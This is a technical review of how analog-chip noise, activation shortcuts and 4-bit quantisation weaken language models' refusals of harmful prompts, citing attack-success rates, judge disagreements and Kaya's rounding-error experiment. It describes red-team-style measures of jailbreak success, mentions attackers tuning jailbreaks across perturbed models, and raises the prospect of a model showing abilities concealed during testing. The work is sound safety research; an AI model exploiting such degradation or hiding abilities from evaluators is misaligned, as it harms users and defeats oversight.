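Activation noise resembles the noise of an optical chip's detectors, while weight noise resembles errors in setting its heaters, rings or modulators. In *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks*, Garg, Lou and colleagues (2021) model analog hardware by adding thermal and shot noise to each output of a matrix product, and weight noise to each weight before the multiplication. A real chip has both kinds, and a designer can sometimes offset more of one by reducing the other. *Silicon microring synapses enable photonic deep learning beyond 9-bit precision* (2021) found that, in a simulated photonic network, raising the weights' precision from 7 to 9 bits made up for a drop in the signal-to-noise ratio from 30 to 20 decibels.

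Researchers often give activation noise as a fraction $\alpha$ of the activations' standard deviation. The formula that gave 2.8 effective bits for IBM's weight errors also works for this noise, with $\alpha$ in place of 0.25. Noise of 5% comes to 5.2 effective bits by the stricter definition, and noise of 10% to 4.2. The number of effective bits also depends on the converter's range. If a few very large activations force the converter to cover 20 standard deviations on either side, the chip needs 6.9 effective bits to keep its noise to 10% of the standard deviation.

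Garg and colleagues use nearly the same conversion and tested it on the image classifier ResNet-50. They ran the network once with thermal noise and once with each layer rounded to the equivalent number of bits. At an average of 4.3 bits, accuracy was 71.2% with noise and 70.0% with rounding. At 3.2 bits, it was 36.5% with noise and 39.1% with rounding.

The conversion is only a rough guide for a language model. A Llama layer multiplies by seven stored weight matrices, and a chip would add noise to every product, whereas a researcher may add it at one point per layer. But the hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) accumulate the outputs of all earlier layers, so noise scaled to them can be larger than the noise in any single product.

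### Refusals and accuracy as the noise rises

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and accuracy in *Aligned but Fragile*. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct harmful prompts from the public test set HarmBench (about 300, judging by the percentages) and scored the replies with three automatic judges. The first, HarmBench's own classifier, is a language model trained to decide whether a reply carries out the harmful request. The second, Llama Guard 3, is Meta's model for labelling content safe or unsafe. The third checks the start of the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

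The table gives the attack success rate according to each judge. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and task accuracy is the average over 11 standard tests.

| Noise in Llama 3 8B | Effective bits | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, $\sigma = 1$ | | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
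| Weights, $\sigma = 1.5$ | | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weights, $\sigma = 2$ | | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activations, 5% | 5.2 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activations, 8% | 4.5 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activations, 10% | 4.2 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activations, 12% | 3.9 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

The weight noise has no entry for effective bits because Liu and colleagues don't give the unit of $\sigma$. $\sigma$ can't be the standard deviation, since most weights in such a model are far smaller than 1 and noise of that size would destroy the model.

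Activation noise of 10% raised the attack success rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, by 15 percentage points and lowered task accuracy by 11 points. The rise in attack success is almost five standard errors if we treat the two sets of replies as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest weight noise raised the attack success rate by 6 points, which is only about two standard errors.

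Activation noise looks worse than weight noise when we compare rows with similar perplexity, but not when we compare rows with similar accuracy. The strongest weight noise and the 8% activation noise both left accuracy at about 60%. At these two settings, the HarmBench classifier found slightly more harmful replies under activation noise, while the other two judges found slightly more under weight noise.

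Qwen2 7B responded differently:

| Noise in Qwen2 7B | Perplexity | Task accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 68.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Weights, $\sigma = 1$ | 10.0 | 65.0% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| Weights, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 13.9 | 62.3% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| Weights, $\sigma = 2$ | 22.1 | 59.6% | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |
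| Activations, 5% | 7.9 | 66.6% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| Activations, 10% | 8.7 | 63.2% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 34.7% |
| Activations, 15% | 10.5 | 57.0% | 33.9% | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| None, but weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 3,232 | 31.3% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |

At 15% activation noise, Qwen2 lost about as much accuracy as Llama 3 did at 10%, but its attack success rate, as scored by the HarmBench classifier, rose by only 4 points. Qwen2 already answered about 30% of the harmful prompts without noise, so it may have had fewer borderline refusals to lose.

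Small changes should also be compared with a baseline, because chatbots' responses vary even on perfect hardware. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) also added Gaussian noise to activations in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*. The noise raised harmful outputs by up to 27% but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. In the simulations of memory chips, by contrast, mathematical ability failed first.

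### When garbled text counts as a harmful reply

The last row for Qwen2 shows how much the judges' results can differ. With a perplexity above 3,000, the model was producing nearly random text. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful replies, while the check for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, because it counts any reply without such a phrase as compliance, even a string of number signs. Llama Guard labelled 72% of these cases unsafe, perhaps because its label depends on the harmful request as well as the reply.

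A milder version of this problem affects Llama 3 at 12% activation noise, where the attack success rate is 23.3%, 56.0% or 62.7%, depending on the judge. At least 32.7% of the replies contained no recognised refusal phrase, yet the HarmBench classifier did not count them as harmful. Without noise, that minimum was 2.7%. Between 10% and 12% noise, the HarmBench figure fell slightly while the other two rose steeply, as one would expect if the model was losing its ability to help anyone.

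Those replies may not all be gibberish. A perplexity of 22 is poor but far from random, and the strongest weight noise produced nearly the same perplexity, yet only 28.3% of replies lacked a refusal phrase. Some replies may have been fluent but vague or off topic, or may have declined in unusual words. Someone would have to read a sample to find out.

A summary of this experiment could therefore report that noise raised the attack success rate by 13, 43 or 54 points, depending on the judge. The phrase check shows that recognisable refusals fell from 86.7% to 44.0%, but it doesn't show that the rest of the replies would help a criminal. An attack success rate for a noisy chip means little unless the report also names the judge and measures how coherent the replies were. Testers could calibrate a judge beforehand by pairing harmful prompts with scrambled text and counting how often it reports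 harm.

Better classifiers also make mistakes. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a word puzzle that concealed a question about laundering money. The model enthusiastically promised a detailed plan, then explained that money laundering is illegal and suggested seeing a financial adviser. The HarmBench classifier labelled this reply harmful. The researchers labelled 120 more examples by hand and retrained the classifier on them before using it.

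### Approximated activations

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference, Zhang and colleagues examined shortcuts that make language models cheaper or more private to run by computing activations inexactly. Some shortcuts replace a complicated function with a polynomial, some set small activations to zero, and others round activations. The researchers tested ten chat models on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench set, most of them blunt.

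Setting small activations to zero gave the most striking results. Llama 3.1 8B normally had a perplexity of 8.05 and gave harmful replies to 0.2% of the requests (the attack success rate). With the smallest quarter of activations set to zero, perplexity rose only to 8.09, but the attack success rate rose to 28.9%. With half set to zero, perplexity was 8.57 and the attack success rate was 57.1%. With 90% set to zero, perplexity passed 200 and the attack success rate fell to almost zero, because the model could no longer write a useful reply.

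This error always removes the smallest values, so it is not random. If part of the refusal signal consists of small activations, the shortcut deletes it, much as a coarse converter would round it to zero. The result therefore suggests a risk from converters with poorly chosen ranges more than from detector noise.

The figures for rounding are harder to accept. Rounding activations to 8 bits supposedly raised the attack success rate to 41.9%. Going from 8 bits to 4 should make the rounding steps about 17 times larger, yet the error that Zhang and colleagues fitted grew only from 0.027 to 0.035. Something other than the number of bits must have caused most of the error, so the 8-bit result is a poor guide to how a good 8-bit converter would perform.

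The researchers then directly added random noise with the same distribution as the errors they had measured, which were roughly Gaussian at the entrance to each feed-forward block. As the noise grew, the attack success rate rose to a peak, then fell sharply as replies broke down into repetition such as "I'm I'm I'm". The table shows some of the peaks for Gaussian noise.

| Model | Attack success rate, no noise → peak | Perplexity, no noise → peak |
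|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% → 56.7% | 7.84 → 7.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% → 69.2% | 8.05 → 14.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0% → 82.6% | 6.71 → 24.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% → 73.2% | 6.13 → 6.40 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.4% → 52.2% | 8.46 → 14.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% → 37.5% | 5.74 → 5.81 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose their safety before their usefulness, and say that the rise to 69.2% in Llama 3.1 had almost no effect on utility. But Llama 3.1's perplexity nearly doubled, so it is a poor example. Llama 2, Mistral and the larger Qwen model support the claim much better. Perplexity was the only measure of usefulness. The results are also worst cases, because each row uses the noise level that produced the most harmful replies.

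For Llama 3.1, the peak came at a noise of 0.075. The activations at that point have a spread of about 0.35, so the noise is 21% of the spread, which corresponds to about 3.1 effective bits. Liu and colleagues stopped at roughly half that noise.

The peaks are also hard to reconcile with the margin model, in which noise that averages zero can't flip more than half of a model's refusals. One explanation is that the noise averages zero where it enters but systematically favours compliance by the time it reaches the output. Another is that a refusal needs several tokens to come out right, each with fresh noise. If each of the first five tokens had a 20% chance of going wrong, 67% of refusals would fail. If the second explanation is right, dynamic noise on an optical chip would be more dangerous than a static error of the same size.

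Zhang and colleagues compared first-layer activations in Llama 2 7B with and without noise. Noise lowered the average cosine similarity between harmful prompts from 0.52 to 0.40, and in a two-dimensional plot these prompts began to overlap with harmless ones. The researchers interpret this as harmful prompts moving into the region occupied by harmless ones. But independent noise lowers the similarity between any two prompts, and noise with 30% of the activations' energy would produce the same drop without pushing harmful prompts in any particular direction.

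Noise in the early layers, the first four in the Llama models, caused most of the damage, and noise in later layers had little effect. This is plausible because an early error passes through the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues got a different ranking when they disturbed the weights of one layer at a time as part of a method for making refusals more robust. Of Llama 3's 32 layers, numbered from 0, they selected 24, 12, 31 and 29 as the most sensitive. A chip designer who can run only a few layers digitally would therefore choose different layers depending on which study they followed.

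Neither study reports how often the models refused harmless prompts. Noise may have made the models worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or just more willing to answer everything, as happened with Phi-3 in IBM's simulation.

### A region in which refusals survive

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, reached a more reassuring result for weights. They picked a random direction $d$ in the space of all weights and moved the model along it. For the weights $\theta_i$ of layer $i$, the change was

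$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

With this many weights, the procedure amounts to adding an independent Gaussian error to every weight, typically $\alpha$ times the size of the layer's weights. One direction at one value of $\alpha$ therefore resembles one chip with static errors.

They tried values of $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5 on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and checked for refusal phrases in the responses to 80 AdvBench requests. Each model refused about as reliably as before within a region around its original weights, which they call the safety basin. Refusals disappeared almost at once at the edge of the basin, while scores on three sets of exam questions changed more gradually. Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B.

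Identifying refusals by set phrases raises the same doubt as before, and garbling does explain the results at the far ends of the range, since Llama 2 wrote nonsense at $\alpha = \pm 0.5$. But its perplexity on ordinary chat prompts stayed low until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction, so a refusal that disappears well before that point was probably replaced by readable text. Scoring the replies with Llama Guard 2 also showed a basin, though this is weaker support if Llama Guard 2 flags garbled replies as readily as its successor seems to.

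The sample replies show how much the effect depends on the particular weight errors. At $\alpha = -0.25$, Llama 2 solved a simple sum about a company's spending but also began a guide to creating computer viruses. At $\alpha = +0.25$, it refused to help with viruses but replied that the sum was unclear. The weight errors in the two cases are equal in size and opposite in sign. These are single examples, but errors of a quarter of the weights' size are also typical of IBM's memory chip, and refusal rates varied widely between simulated copies of that chip.

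The sharp threshold looks different from the gradual rise that Liu and colleagues found. AdvBench requests resemble one another, so a static error may push them all in the same direction and flip the model's response to most of them at about the same noise level. HarmBench prompts are more varied, so they probably fail at different noise levels.

Other studies also find a safe region, but its width is uncertain. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench under weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. If that model's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, this is a relative error of 15%, or 3.6 effective bits. But the average would also be 0.9 if nine chips refused every AdvBench prompt and a tenth refused none. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AsFT*, call the basin narrow.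 They found that safety falls quickly when the weights move at right angles to the line joining the unaligned model to its safety-trained version. Random errors are almost always nearly at right angles to that line, because the space of weights has billions of dimensions.

Noise can also stop an attack from working. Peng and colleagues tried six published jailbreak prompts developed against Llama 2. Four worked on the original weights, but some slightly altered copies of the model resisted them much better. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) use this effect as a defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They add random noise to the prompt's token embeddings and combine the results to generate each token of the reply.

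Such jailbreaks are fragile because attackers tuned them to one set of weights. If a laboratory tests an optical chip only with jailbreaks developed on the digital model, the chip may look safer than it is. An attacker who can send prompts to the chip would develop new jailbreaks there. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could also tune a prompt to work on many altered copies of a model at once.

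## Rounding error compared with random noise of the same size

Converter rounding and wrongly set weights cause repeatable errors, unlike random noise. Digital quantisation causes repeatable errors without random noise, and its effect on refusals is easier to study because the chat models on phones and laptops are usually rounded to 4 bits per weight. If rounding errors affect refusals the same way as random errors of the same size, noise experiments are a fair guide to the effects of converter rounding. If they don't, a chip's effective number of bits is a poor measure of its safety.

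### Audits that disagree

Several groups have compared the safety of rounded models and their originals, with conflicting results. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) put 1,067 risky questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared 4-bit methods including AWQ, which rescales weights before rounding them, and QUIK, which leaves the most influential ones unrounded. With Llama, QUIK kept the share of safe replies at 93%, while AWQ lowered it to 89.5%. With Mistral, AWQ did better, lowering the share from 84.8% to 83.1%, while QUIK lowered it to 76.4%. The audit covers 66 rounded models, according to Kaya, and no method was consistently the safest.

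The same researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. A copy of Llama without its refusal direction scored 73.9%, the same as the original, although only 63% of its replies to the risky questions were safe. An audit that relied on such a test would have missed the difference.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports much larger changes across 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. According to an AI judge, refusal rates changed by up to 56.8 percentage points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ, another 4-bit method. With Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for running models on ordinary computers, they changed by at most 2.7 points.

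Some of the largest losses may reflect broken text. On a more direct measure of refusal, Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while its text-quality scores rose. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which gives the same quality figures, attributes the higher scores to repetitive, degenerate output. Broken text is a less likely explanation for Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 21 to 23 points while its quality score hardly changed.

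AWQ looks much safer in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which is based on about 322,000 replies from nine models. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of them. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Prasad and Pal also varied the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable, even when the average attack success rate changed little. Combining rounding with a high temperature usually did no more damage than expected from their separate effects. This is mildly reassuring for optical chips, which combine rounding with fresh noise, although sampling affects only the choice of token.

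Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found no increase in harmful replies at 4 bits in any of their six models. They also measured how well each model's internal state separated harmful prompts from harmless ones before it began to reply. In Qwen3 1.7B this separation weakened slightly, but the share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. A slightly weaker separation therefore need not lead to more harmful replies, at least on plain harmful requests.

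### Rounding the attention cache

These audits rounded weights, but an optical chip also rounds activations. Xu and colleagues studied the closest digital equivalent, rounding the key-value cache, in eleven models. Refusals often held steady as the number of bits fell, then collapsed within one or two steps. The collapse began at 6 bits in Qwen2.5 7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma 2 9B, so no single setting below 8 bits was safe for every model.

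The table shows how often some of the models refused 520 harmful requests, before and after rounding.

| Model | Bits in the cache | Perplexity | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 4 | 5.3 → 5.5 | 91.9% → 88.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | 5.3 → 6.7 | 91.9% → 74.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 5.5 → 27.4 | 96.9% → 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 6.4 → 31.0 | 93.1% → 96.3% |
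| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Mistral lost 15.2% of its refusals, but its overall refusal rate barely moved. The percentages imply that it newly answered 50 requests and newly refused 44. Xu and colleagues present the lost refusals as a silent failure, but this pattern looks more like close decisions flipping in both directions than a loss of safety.

Yi is better evidence that perplexity can fail to show a real loss. At 4 bits, it answered 26 requests it had previously refused and refused 8 it had previously answered, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, the typical difference would be about 6, so a difference of 18 is unlikely to be chance. At 3 bits, Yi lost 17 points, and its perplexity of 6.7 might still look acceptable to an operator.

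Anyone who checked Qwen's perplexity would have noticed the problem. The classifier also labelled 97% of the 4-bit version's responses to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, so the model could no longer tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Llama failed differently. At 3 bits, it refused slightly more harmful requests, but its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 7.6% to 30.4%.

The number of bits matters less than how the format uses them. In a widely used serving program, an 8-bit floating-point cache made Qwen answer 30.3% of the requests it had refused. The figure was 7.1% with another 8-bit floating-point format and 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding to 256 evenly spaced levels. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for each number's scale, which leaves fewer for its exact value.

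### Three models and their 4-bit copies

None of this work can show whether the pattern of the rounding error matters or whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Kaya's November 2026 experiment tests this by comparing three small chat models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B) with altered copies of themselves on the same prompts.

Kaya used two kinds of test. In one, the model had to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had already begun. In the other, it received jailbreak prompts from a public collection and began the reply itself. Another language model judged whether the reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya wrote down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data.

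The 8-bit copies served as a control. Only 35% of the Llama copy's replies and 7% to 8% of the Qwen copies' replies matched the originals' word for word. Verdicts on individual prompts often changed too, but the overall rates did not. A changed verdict on a single prompt is therefore not evidence that rounding has weakened a model's safety.

At 4 bits, two of the models did change, in opposite directions. Llama's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others. The share of harmful replies that Qwen2.5 continued rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Llama showed no significant change on the harmful replies, Qwen2.5 showed none on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3 showed none on either test.

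Llama's refusals of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%. This suggests that Llama had become more likely to refuse requests in that style, rather than better at recognising harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

A small audit can easily raise a false alarm. On a preliminary set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3 complied 10 points more often than the original, which would have looked like clear damage if Kaya had stopped there. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

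### Changing the pattern but not the size

To separate the pattern of the error from its size, Kaya subtracted the original weights $W$ from the rounded ones and added multiples of the difference back to the original:

$$E = W_{\text{rounded}} - W, \qquad W' = W + aE$$

Setting $a = 1$ reproduces the 4-bit copy, and $a = -1$ reverses every error, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.01 is instead lowered by 0.01. For each of the two models that had changed, Kaya also made six copies with random errors of the same size as the real ones. Kaya made three by shuffling the real errors among neighbouring weights and the other three by using Gaussian noise.

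The typical error was about 9% of the size of the weights. The conversion that gave 2.8 effective bits for IBM's memory chip gives 4.3 effective bits here under the stricter definition and 6.1 under the looser one.

The table gives the change in each rate, in percentage points, for the test in which that model had changed. It also gives the increase, in nats, in log-loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). Kaya measured log-loss on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

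| Error added to the weights | Llama: compliance with jailbreaks | Llama: log-loss | Qwen2.5: continued harmful replies | Qwen2.5: log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | −10.3 | +0.04 | +6.2 | +0.14 |
| Rounding error, reversed | +3.7 | +0.06 | −3.0 | +0.13 |
| Rounding error, halved | −5.8 | +0.005 | +2.7 | +0.03 |
| Rounding error, doubled | −17.8 | +0.22 | +10.7 | +0.86 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +0.07 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | +0.16 to +0.18 |
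| Gaussian error, three draws | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +0.06 to +0.07 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +0.14 to +0.18 |
| Average of the six random draws | −1.1 | | +0.4 | |

Reversing the rounding errors changed the sign of the estimate in both models. If Llama responded to any disturbance by refusing more, the reversal would have made no difference. Neither reversed estimate is significant by itself, but each is clearly different from the result with the real rounding error. Scaling the error scaled the effect nearly in proportion.

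The margin model offers a way to read these numbers. Errors that push refusal margins in one direction should push them the other way when reversed, whereas the damage from mere scatter should be the same for an error and its mirror image. Half the difference between the real and reversed results therefore estimates the directed push, and half their sum estimates the rest:

$$\text{Llama: } \frac{-10.3 - 3.7}{2} = -7.0, \qquad \frac{-10.3 + 3.7}{2} = -3.3$$

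For Qwen2.5 the two parts are +4.6 and +1.6. In both models, the directed push accounts for most of the change.

The halved error raised Llama's perplexity on this text by only about 0.5%, which most people would ignore, but the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Anyone who relies on perplexity as a check could therefore miss the change. The model became more cautious in this case, but a different error of the same size could just as easily have made it less cautious.

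### Is rounding worse than a random error?

Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that rounding errors generally have larger effects than random ones. Some individual effects were large, even though the averages were −1.1 and +0.4. In Llama, three of the six random errors changed compliance by 6 points or more, and the 95% interval for each change excludes zero.

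The standard deviation of Llama's six random results is 5.0 points, so the result with real rounding error is only 1.8 standard deviations from their average. If the effects of random errors follow a normal curve, a seventh draw would differ from the average by at least that much about 15% of the time. For Qwen2.5, whose random results vary less, this would happen about 5% of the time. Kaya's statistical test compares the rounding error with these six draws. Showing that the rounding error is unusual among random errors in general would require many more.

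The rounding error in a 4-bit model may thus behave like a single lucky or unlucky draw of random noise. This would also explain why formats with the same number of bits can have different effects. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either of Kaya's affected models. AWQ raised Qwen2.5's harmful continuations by 4.8 points but had almost no effect on Llama. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points. It left Qwen2.5's harmful continuations almost unchanged, even though it increased that model's log-loss more than any other working format did.

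In Llama, the errors from MXFP4 are nearly orthogonal to those from the default format, with a typical cosine of only 0.07, yet both formats made the model less compliant. This could be a coincidence, or the errors may share some feature that the cosine doesn't capture. The shuffled errors also lowered Llama's compliance in all three draws, by 4.8 points on average, while the Gaussian errors did not. This may be partly because shuffling preserves the set of error values within each group of 64 weights, but three draws of each kind are too few to tell.

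Kaya's results partly explain the conflicting audits. Kadadekar also found only small changes with Q4_K_M, but the two disagree about Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ. The model's refusals fell by 21 points in Kadadekar's tests, while its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's. The two copies have the same name and number of bits, but different software can round the same weights differently, and the prompts also differed.

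The experiment has other limits. All three models are small, and the software always picked the most likely token, which commercial chatbots often do not. Most replies were cut off at the length limit. Only Kaya labelled replies by hand, and only for the test with replies already begun. Based on those labels, Qwen2.5's increase was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

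### Why stronger noise weakened refusals

Liu and colleagues found that random weight noise raised the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B at every level, whereas Kaya's random errors had almost no average effect. The amount of noise probably explains much of the difference. Judging by perplexity, Liu and colleagues' weight noise increased log-loss by 0.23 to 0.92 nats. In Kaya's two affected models, rounding increased log-loss by only 0.04 and 0.14 nats, and the random errors increased it by 0.06 to 0.18.

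These doses are not strictly comparable, because the texts were different. Kaya used replies that the original model had written itself, which it could predict very well. Llama's log-loss on them was 0.20 nats before rounding, compared with 2.12 for Llama 3 on the Wikipedia text that Liu and colleagues used. The same weight error would probably raise the log-loss more on Wikipedia, where the model predicts the next word less well, so the real gap between the doses is probably smaller than the measured gap.

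A simple formula shows why the dose should matter. Let $a$ be the size of a weight error relative to Kaya's. The change in the refusal rate is then roughly

$$\Delta \approx \beta a + \kappa a^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the directed push, which differs between error patterns and averages zero over many random ones. The $\kappa$ term represents scatter, which has the same average effect for every error pattern. When errors are small, $\beta a$ is the larger term, so the result depends mainly on which pattern occurs. As the errors grow, $\kappa a^2$ becomes comparable to $\beta a$, and a consistent effect appears. In a model that refuses most borderline prompts, this effect is fewer refusals.

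IBM's simulation allows a rough check. Its weight errors were about a quarter of the size of the weights, or 2.7 times Kaya's, and Phi-3's refusal rate fell by 8.7 points on average. If this loss grows with the square of the error, it should be about 1.2 points at Kaya's level. The standard deviation between simulated chips was 6.7 points and should shrink only in proportion to the error, to about 2.5, so an experiment with six random draws could easily miss the average loss.

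Liu and colleagues' results lead to a similar estimate. Their weakest weight noise raised Llama 3's attack success rate by 4.0 points and degraded the model by 0.23 nats. Kaya's random errors degraded Llama by 0.066 nats on average, which would correspond to an increase of about 1.2 points if the effect scaled proportionally. Kaya's interval for the average change in compliance, −4.0 to +1.8 points, includes an increase of that size, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. The estimate is crude because the models and prompts differ, and stronger noise in Liu and colleagues' tests did not raise the attack success rate in proportion.

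This explanation covers only errors in weights. Kaya did not test activation noise, so the small averages in that experiment are not evidence that detector noise is harmless.

### Rounding, fixed errors and fresh noise in optical chips

For an optical chip, whether errors repeat or are new each time may matter as much as the number of effective bits. Converters that round the weights produce the same error in every chip of the same design that runs the same model with the same scaling. If this error pushes the model towards compliance, it will do so in every unit sold. A manufacturer could find the problem by simulating the rounding on a digital computer, but would need to repeat the test after any change to the converters' range or to how the software scales blocks of numbers, because each change creates a new rounding error.

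Errors from wrongly set heaters or rings are more like Kaya's random draws, with one fixed draw for each chip. With errors of about 9%, Llama's jailbreak compliance rate might be 7 points lower on one chip and 6 points higher on another, even though the average over many chips hardly changed. Recalibrating a chip could also change the model's refusal rate, because the remaining errors form a new pattern. An operator who checked only accuracy after recalibration could easily miss this change.

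Noise that keeps changing should partly average out. If a chip switched at random between the six error patterns that Kaya tried on Llama for each prompt, compliance over a long test would change by about −1.1 points, the average of the six, whereas a single fixed pattern could change it by −7.3 or +6.5. Noise in modulators that reset the weights for each operation should behave somewhat like this, except that it also changes within a reply. The refusal rate could then be steadier than on a chip with fixed errors of the same size, although the reply to any one prompt would be less predictable.

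The averaging removes $\beta$ but not $\kappa$. Losing one effective bit doubles the error, which doubles the directed push but quadruples the effect of scatter. Many published optical chips have fewer than the 4.3 effective bits that correspond to Kaya's errors, so scatter could matter more on them than in Kaya's tests.

Chips that also compute attention optically would add errors to the keys and values. In eight of the nine main models that Xu and colleagues studied, rounding only the keys caused at least three quarters of the damage to refusals. If analog errors behave similarly, a designer with room for only a few high-precision converters should probably use them for the keys. The sensitive layers vary by model. Rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals on a small prompt set, while the most sensitive layer in Gemma 2 9B accounted for only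 5.4%.

A laboratory with an optical chip could repeat Kaya's experiment using the chip's fixed errors. It would measure how far each weight is from its intended value, then add those errors to one digital copy of the model and subtract them from another. If the refusal rate rose in one copy and fell in the other, the chip's pattern of errors would be the likely cause. If it fell in both, the size of the errors would be the more likely cause, and the chip would need greater precision.

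## Honesty and calibration under noise and low precision

Even if an analog chip left every refusal intact, the model running on it might state more falsehoods, show abilities it had concealed during testing, or sound surer than its accuracy justifies. All the evidence on these changes comes from ordinary digital machines, and nobody appears to have published a truthfulness or calibration result for a language model on analog hardware of any kind. Feng and colleagues reported only benchmark accuracy for the models they ran on analog memory chips, and *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* reports only perplexity and accuracy for its simulations.

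### Truthfulness at 4 bits and below

The usual test is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories designed to elicit common misconceptions. When it came out, the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

Rounding to 4 bits seems to change this score very little in small models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Their multiple-choice scores changed by between −1.3 and +0.9 points, and none of the changes was significant. But 3% to 8% of individual answers switched between right and wrong. In Llama 3.2 1B, about 50 answers switched, for a net loss of 8 correct answers, about what chance would produce.

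HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, gave less stable results. Scores changed significantly at 4 bits for six of the eight models; three rose and three fell. The scoring method could reverse the result. SmolLM2 1.7B gained 9.8 points when Abbas and colleagues compared the average log-probability of each full answer, but lost 13.6 points when they had the model pick a letter. A change of several points after a move to new hardware may therefore depend as much on the test format as on the model's factual accuracy.

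The same study found that rounding activations to 8 bits made answers depend on which other questions were in the same batch. Rearranging a batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as switching to 8 bits did. Tests that compare an optical chip with a digital machine should therefore use identical batches on both.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models were also asked to label plain statements, such as "The city of X is in Y", and their negations as true or false. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The 2-bit versions replace groups of weights with entries from shared codebooks.

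| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain statements | Negated statements | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers: truthful | Written answers: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
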